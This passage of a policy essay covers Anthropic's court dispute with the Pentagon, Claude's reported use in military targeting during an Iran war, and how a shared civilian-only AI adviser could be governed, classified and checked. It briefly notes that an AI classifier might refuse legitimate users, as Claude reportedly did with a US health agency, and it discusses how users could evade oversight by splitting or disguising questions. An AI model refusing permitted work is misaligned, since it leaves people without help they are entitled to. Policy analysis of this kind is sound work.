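Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a military that depends on an AI supplier faces operational uncertainty if the supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Seventeen former senior security officials disagreed in an October court filing, arguing that companies cannot promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Both concerns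 are reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed its own by buying from another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

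### Claude and the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The order allowed six months to phase Claude out, so the military could still use it. The Hans India reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps officers identify targets, and that the military used it during the strikes. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Pentagon staff used Claude largely to sort through intelligence. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and says humans make the final decisions.

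No one has publicly established what part Claude played in any particular strike. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike, which is consistent with Anthropic's account in court that it cannot see how the military uses its model.

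The UN's panel could not assess the strike because its work is limited to the non-military domain. Anthropic's terms would not necessarily have forbidden Claude's involvement either, even if Claude had suggested the school as a target, because they bar lethal autonomous warfare and the military says that a person decides. How much that person decides is unclear. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers must have shared the work, and planners may have chosen some targets in advance, but only the military can tell how closely anyone checked each one.

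## What a civilian-only rule for a shared AI adviser would have to settle

Current military exclusions and company bans apply to AI that one company or one government controls. In the version of a shared AI adviser considered here, a group of states jointly runs a system that answers questions better than any human expert, and each state agrees to ask it only civilian questions. A health ministry could ask how to design a vaccine trial, but an army could not ask how to win a battle.

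### Existing proposals

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Its appeal was safety, since it can do less by itself than an AI that acts. But people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended, according to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. Limiting an AI to answers does not limit it to peaceful purposes, because it can still provide a blueprint.

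Several later plans would have states build advanced AI together. The closest to a civilian-only adviser is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, defined it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as pooled AI infrastructure run "for civilian rather than military purposes". He would give the whole world some remote access to the project's best systems, perhaps with a cap on use, so that countries could work on their own problems.

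However, Brundage wrote "I'm not sure" about military uses and sketched some possibilities. Governments could negotiate separate limits on less advanced military AI, such as autonomous weapons, and use the project's technology to check compliance. Or the project could allow military work, perhaps only defensive work, and share the results widely so that no one gains an advantage in attack.

Other plans have no civilian limit. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of mid-sized powers that cannot individually match the United States or China, and expect it to "strengthen their military capabilities". They also warn defence planners against depending on AI models whose licences restrict military use, such as Meta's Llama. A civilian-only rule would remove one of these states' reasons for joining.

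*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded to run communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project could ban "particularly dangerous uses" of AI, and its members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. These limits resemble the NPT's ban on explosives more than the IAEA Statute's ban on any military purpose. The choice of Intelsat reflects Forethought's expectations about how AGI will be used. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) predicts that AGI will serve mainly commercial purposes, rather than military or scientific ones.

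*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a European design that sorts work by sensitivity. Research with both civilian and military potential, such as some cybersecurity work, would go to in-house teams under tight security. This controls who sees the work, but a member's army could still have access.

The effect of a civilian-only rule also depends on whether the shared system is the only one of its kind. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop AI beyond a set level. If that facility had a civilian-only rule, no army anywhere could lawfully use the best AI. If members kept national projects of similar quality, their armies could use those instead, so the rule would be easy to obey but would achieve little.

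No published plan for a shared AI adviser appears to define which questions count as civilian. Drafters would have to start from rules written for other fields, and the nuclear rules are the most developed.

### Three rules and five questions

Applied to an AI adviser instead of uranium, a no-military-use rule would bar any question asked to further a military purpose. The counterpart of the no-explosive-use rule would be a weapons-list rule, which would bar questions about a short list of weapons, such as nuclear, biological and chemical ones, no matter who asks. A declared-use rule would require users to state what an answer is for and forbid them to use it for anything else. Only the no-military-use rule would make the adviser civilian-only, because an army could ask most questions under a weapons-list rule and any question whose purpose it was willing to declare under a declared-use rule.

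Suppose users ask how to make a ship's propeller quieter, how to keep a soldier with a leg wound alive until a surgeon is available, how to schedule 40 lorries to supply 200 depots, how to route a ship around storms, and how to design a small reactor for a remote base. None of these questions is about a weapon, and each has a civilian version.

| Question | No-military-use rule | Weapons-list rule | Declared-use rule |
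|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter ship propellers | Yes for a ferry, no for a warship | Yes | Yes, but a ferry design may not go on a warship |
| Battlefield medicine | No, unless the rule exempts medical care | Yes | Yes, if the army declares the purpose |
| Supply scheduling | Yes for shops, no for an army | Yes | Yes, but a plan declared for shops may not supply an army |
| Weather routing | Yes for a merchant ship, no for a warship, unclear for a mixed cargo | Yes | Yes, if the owner declares both cargoes |
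| Reactor for a remote base | Yes for a research station, no for a military radar post | Yes, unless the question extends to making weapons-grade fuel | Yes, if the user declares what the base is for |

The weapons-list rule gives nearly the same result in every row, and whoever applies it only has to read the question. The other two rules depend on facts outside the question, which differ from case to case.

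The declared-use rule would be hard to enforce for propeller advice at a shipyard that builds both ferries and frigates. Its engineers may ask the adviser about a ferry in good faith and later use the answer on a frigate. That would break the rule, but an inspector who examined the frigate could not tell whether the idea came from the adviser, a textbook or the engineers themselves.

Under the no-military-use rule, an ambulance crew could ask how to stop bleeding but an army medic could not, a result few people would defend. Drafters could exempt medical care, as Australia's uranium agreement with China does for diagnostic isotopes. They should recognise this as a concession, because treating wounded soldiers serves a military purpose: an army whose wounded recover sooner can fight for longer.

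The no-military-use rule is weakest for supply scheduling. A scheduling question consists of numbers, distances and delivery times, and nothing in it shows whether the depots hold bread or artillery shells. An army could remove every trace of its military purpose from the question and still get an equally good answer. This matters because supply decides much of what an army can do.

Weather routing raises the problem of mixed use. Officials can apply a peaceful-use condition to a share of mixed uranium, but a ship that carries 60% civilian freight and 40% army stores needs a single route, so the adviser cannot help only the civilian share. The drafters would need a test based on the main purpose, or a threshold for the military share above which the whole cargo counts as military.

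Nuclear law already treats the remote base in three different ways. The IAEA could not help with a reactor for a military radar post, the NPT allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to build one, and Euratom, on the Court of Justice's reading, does not cover it. A research station that soldiers supply and maintain would need a separate ruling.

### Who classifies a question

The easiest method is to let users or their governments decide whether a question is civilian. Paragraph 14 also leaves the choice of a military use to the state, but the notice and arrangement it requires give outsiders a chance to ask about that use. A government that only ticked a box marked "civilian" would give them no such chance.

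An international staff could classify questions, as the IAEA Secretariat judges nuclear accounts, but there would be far too many questions to review. If 10,000 people each asked 20 questions a day, and a reviewer needed two minutes per question, the work would take more than 800 reviewers. A board of governments could write the rules and hear appeals, but it could not vote on individual questions.

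Software would therefore do most of the classifying, and the obvious choice is the adviser itself. A system that knows more than any expert should be good at recognising that an odd question about pumps is really about a submarine. But the members would have to trust whoever trained it, and it might refuse legitimate users, as Claude did with an American health agency. A civilian-only rule would belong among the AI's basic instructions. Forethought's draft treaty would require two-thirds of the votes to set limits on those instructions, and Brundage suggests that governments and the public should both have a say in them.

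Any classifier has to turn a matter of degree into a yes or a no. In *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), CESAER, an association of universities, accepts yes-or-no sorting for legal compliance, such as export controls. But it argues that all advanced technology in strategic fields has some relevance to defence, so for research programmes the question is "one of degree, not kind". Complying with a treaty on an AI adviser would be a legal matter, so the treaty could use a yes-or-no test, but it would need to state how much military relevance is too much. The threshold for propellers may not suit weather routing.

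Alternatively, the rule could classify users rather than their questions, much as CERN does with institutes. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* provides that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the physicist John Ellis describes how CERN applies this. It broke off talks with one institute that turned out to work on military lasers and with another that worked on ballistic missiles. It does cooperate with some institutes that do military research, but only with their civilian groups, and only if a physical fence separates those groups from the military ones.

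An adviser could have a fence of this kind. Hospitals, universities and companies would get accounts, while armed forces and the military divisions of contractors would not, so nobody would have to judge what a question was for. But account holders could still talk to people without accounts. Ellis concedes that CERN finds it hard to check whether each of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers respects its peaceful mission.

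The rule would also need careful wording. Ellis finds the French text of the CERN Convention clearer than the English, because it commits the laboratory to refrain from any activity for military purposes. The English text could be read more narrowly, as covering only work that meets a need the military has expressed. If the adviser's rule were read that way, a university could ask the adviser about quiet propellers that a navy would want, as long as no navy had requested them.

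### When an exemption begins and ends

Even a strict rule would probably have exemptions, such as for medical care or rescue at sea. The drafters would have to decide where each exemption starts, and that starting point would correspond to the point of withdrawal in paragraph 14.

A military design usually begins with general questions. An engineer might ask why propellers make noise, then which blade shapes reduce it, and finally which shape suits a particular submarine. The reasoning that keeps enrichment for a navy under safeguards would make the first two questions civilian and the last military, because only that question includes details of a military vessel. This line is workable and similar to the one Euratom draws at special processing.

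If only the final military step counts as military, a government can't claim that an exemption covers all the research behind a field hospital, as Canada wanted to withdraw its uranium from safeguards before enrichment. But under a ban, the same line lets an engineer use the adviser for everything up to the forbidden question and do the last step without it.

Submarine fuel comes back under safeguards when it leaves military use, but an army cannot give back what it has learned from an AI adviser. When an exemption ends, the members could only withdraw permission to ask more questions, for example by closing a field hospital's account once a disaster is over.

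The members would also have to decide whether militaries may use the adviser's answers once they are published. CERN's Convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so any army can read them. This is consistent with its civilian-only rule, which limits what CERN itself works on. CERN's agreements with institutes in non-member countries also require both sides to use the results for non-military purposes only, which is much harder to check. If anyone may use the adviser's published answers, a defence ministry can pay a university to ask a question and publish the reply. If militaries may not use them, every military engineer who reads a journal has to find out where each idea came from. The members would have little choice but to leave published answers free to use and accept that militaries will use some of them.

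### What a checker may see

Military secrecy is the main obstacle to checking submarine fuel, but it would matter less under a rule that banned all military use. Nobody could have a legitimate military secret to protect, so a user's claim that the purpose is classified would be a reason to refuse the question.

Civilian users have secrets as well. A company's questions might reveal its next product, and a trade ministry's might reveal the concessions it is ready to make. If every member could read every question, users would stop asking valuable ones. A joint staff could hold the log of questions instead and open part of it only when a member made a specific complaint. Software could also search the log where it is stored and report to inspectors only that it had found a suspicious pattern, much as the information barriers used on nuclear material do.

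How useful the log is depends on the rule. A checker can enforce a list of banned weapons topics from the logged questions alone. Under a no-military-use rule, the checker also needs to know who asked and why. Under a declared-use rule, the checker has to see how the answer was used in the ferry yard or the shop. Those last two checks again require access to places where states keep secrets.

Users could also hide a military project by dividing it up. Ten researchers at ten universities might each ask an innocent question, and only someone who read all ten would recognise a submarine project. The checker therefore has to be able to connect questions from different users, which is the ability that makes companies and governments nervous about the log.

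### Whether the names matter

Rockwood's test for a paragraph 14 arrangement is whether it would still be acceptable if the parties' names were changed. The staff could easily apply this test to a classifier by submitting the same question twice, once as a Canadian coastguard and once as an Iranian one, and comparing the replies.

Under a no-military-use rule, the classifier would need information on the kind of user, because a coastguard and a navy may ask in identical words. It would not need the user's nationality, so the staff could pass on "coastguard, unarmed ships" and remove the country. Any difference in how countries are treated would then have to be based on facts, such as whether the coastguard also commands armed vessels in wartime.

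Voting rules could undo this. In Forethought's draft the United States holds 52% of the votes, and most decisions need a simple majority. The list of major decisions includes the limits on the AI's instructions but does not mention rulings on particular questions, so the United States could decide alone that an ally's question was civilian and a rival's was not. With the other founding members, who hold 15%, it would just reach the two-thirds needed to write the rules. Forethought chose this distribution to make American participation plausible, but it would make a civilian-only rule hard for others to trust.

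### Uranium and answers

Nuclear accounting depends on weighing uranium, a method that doesn't work for an AI's answers. If a ferry company passes a propeller design to a navy, the company still has the design, so an inventory would show no loss. Both can then copy it again. A member could also collect thousands of answers to train its own AI, which no common rule would cover.

The adviser's answers have no equivalent of the significant quantity either. A single sentence might solve a military problem while a thousand pages might be useless, so a checker could not say how much leakage was too much.

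Some of an AI adviser's answers need further work before they can be used, as uranium needs enrichment. A propeller design requires a shipyard, and a reactor design requires fuel and years of construction, so outsiders have time to notice. They would not have that time with a supply schedule, which can be used immediately.

Every question to the adviser passes through the shared computers, so the members can record it, whereas no inspector can watch a submarine's reactor on patrol. But the log would not show what users later did with the advice. The members would be like nuclear inspectors who had excellent records of fuel leaving the factory but none of its use in the submarine.

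The log exists only if the members keep the system on shared computers. In the staged release that Petropoulos and colleagues describe, the institution would publish its safer models, license riskier ones to selected firms, and offer the most dangerous only as a service it runs itself. Once a firm or an army has its own copy of a model, it can ask anything without leaving a record. Brundage would eventually place weaker models in secure data centres around the world, and perhaps publish some. The members could enforce a civilian-only rule reliably on the hosted system, but hardly at all on the distributed ones.

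If a state broke its promise, the members could also close its access to a hosted adviser the same day, whereas a supplier of submarine fuel cannot switch off a sealed reactor. The state would keep its old answers but get no new ones, which would be a serious loss if it relied on the adviser for its hospitals and power grid. Forethought's plan goes further and gives the leaders of all founding members access to switches that shut down the data centres.

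Nuclear verification methods suit the hardware behind a shared AI adviser much better than the answers it gives. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the computing hardware behind advanced AI is countable and scarce. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. Such checks could help to show that no member is secretly training a rival to the shared adviser, but they could not show whether a member's question to the adviser was about a civilian ship or a warship.

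### A narrow ban that holds or a broad one that leaks

The strongest reason for a narrow ban is that the members could enforce it. A weapons list applies to every user in the same way, a checker can verify compliance from the log, and almost every government has some interest in keeping biological weapons away from the others. Other AI treaty proposals also favour narrow limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would keep its limits on AI research "as narrow as possible". The online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* recommends starting with a treaty that sets a few red lines and adding an IAEA-style inspectorate later, arguing that enforcement and political will are the main obstacles.

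A broad ban also puts the governments that obey it at a disadvantage. They lose the adviser's help with wounded soldiers, while a government that cheats gets the same answers by sending its questions through a university. If members come to believe that others are cheating, they have a reason to cheat too.

Governments have often loosened broad civilian rules when they felt threatened. Horizon Europe, the EU's shared research programme, was exclusively civilian until June 2026, when its innovation agency launched a €100 million defence scheme, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Altmann and colleagues report similar changes elsewhere. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that rules out civil clauses, which are German universities' pledges to do only peaceful research. Flanders in effect barred public money for military research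 at civilian institutions from the 1990s, narrowed the ban in 2018 to research that supports offensive weapons, and has since loosened the rules again, which is a warning about narrow bans as well.

But some broad rules have lasted. CERN has kept its civilian-only rule since 1954, and Ellis credits the rule with allowing Indians and Pakistanis, or Iranians and Americans, to work together there. Particle physics is an easy case, though, because armies have little immediate use for its results. A similar rule would come under much more pressure if it covered an adviser that could improve any army's logistics.

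A ban on military use can still limit the help a military gets, even if some disguised questions get through. A navy that disguises its question has to leave out the hull, the speed and the sonar it hopes to evade, which are the details that would make the advice most useful. It also cannot let the adviser work through its secret test data for weeks. The ban therefore hinders a military most on problems that need secret details and least on general ones such as scheduling. The size of this effect depends on how capable the adviser is, because a more capable one could say more in reply to a vaguer question.

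Under the narrow ban, the adviser would avoid three kinds of weapon but could still help every member build better missiles, drones and submarines. Sharing it might preserve the balance among members, since all of them could use it. But states outside the group would face stronger armies and have good reason to build a rival system with no rules. This is a serious objection to banning only a list of weapons if the shared adviser is meant to slow an arms race.

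The members could adopt both rules if they kept them separate. The adviser would refuse questions on the weapons list from everyone, and anyone who tried to get around the refusal would lose access. A separate clause would deny accounts to armed forces, with published exceptions for medicine and rescue and milder penalties for a breach. Nuclear trade already combines suppliers' broad conditions with the NPT's narrower ban on bombs. When a government gets around a supplier's condition, or persuades the supplier to drop it, the NPT's ban still applies.
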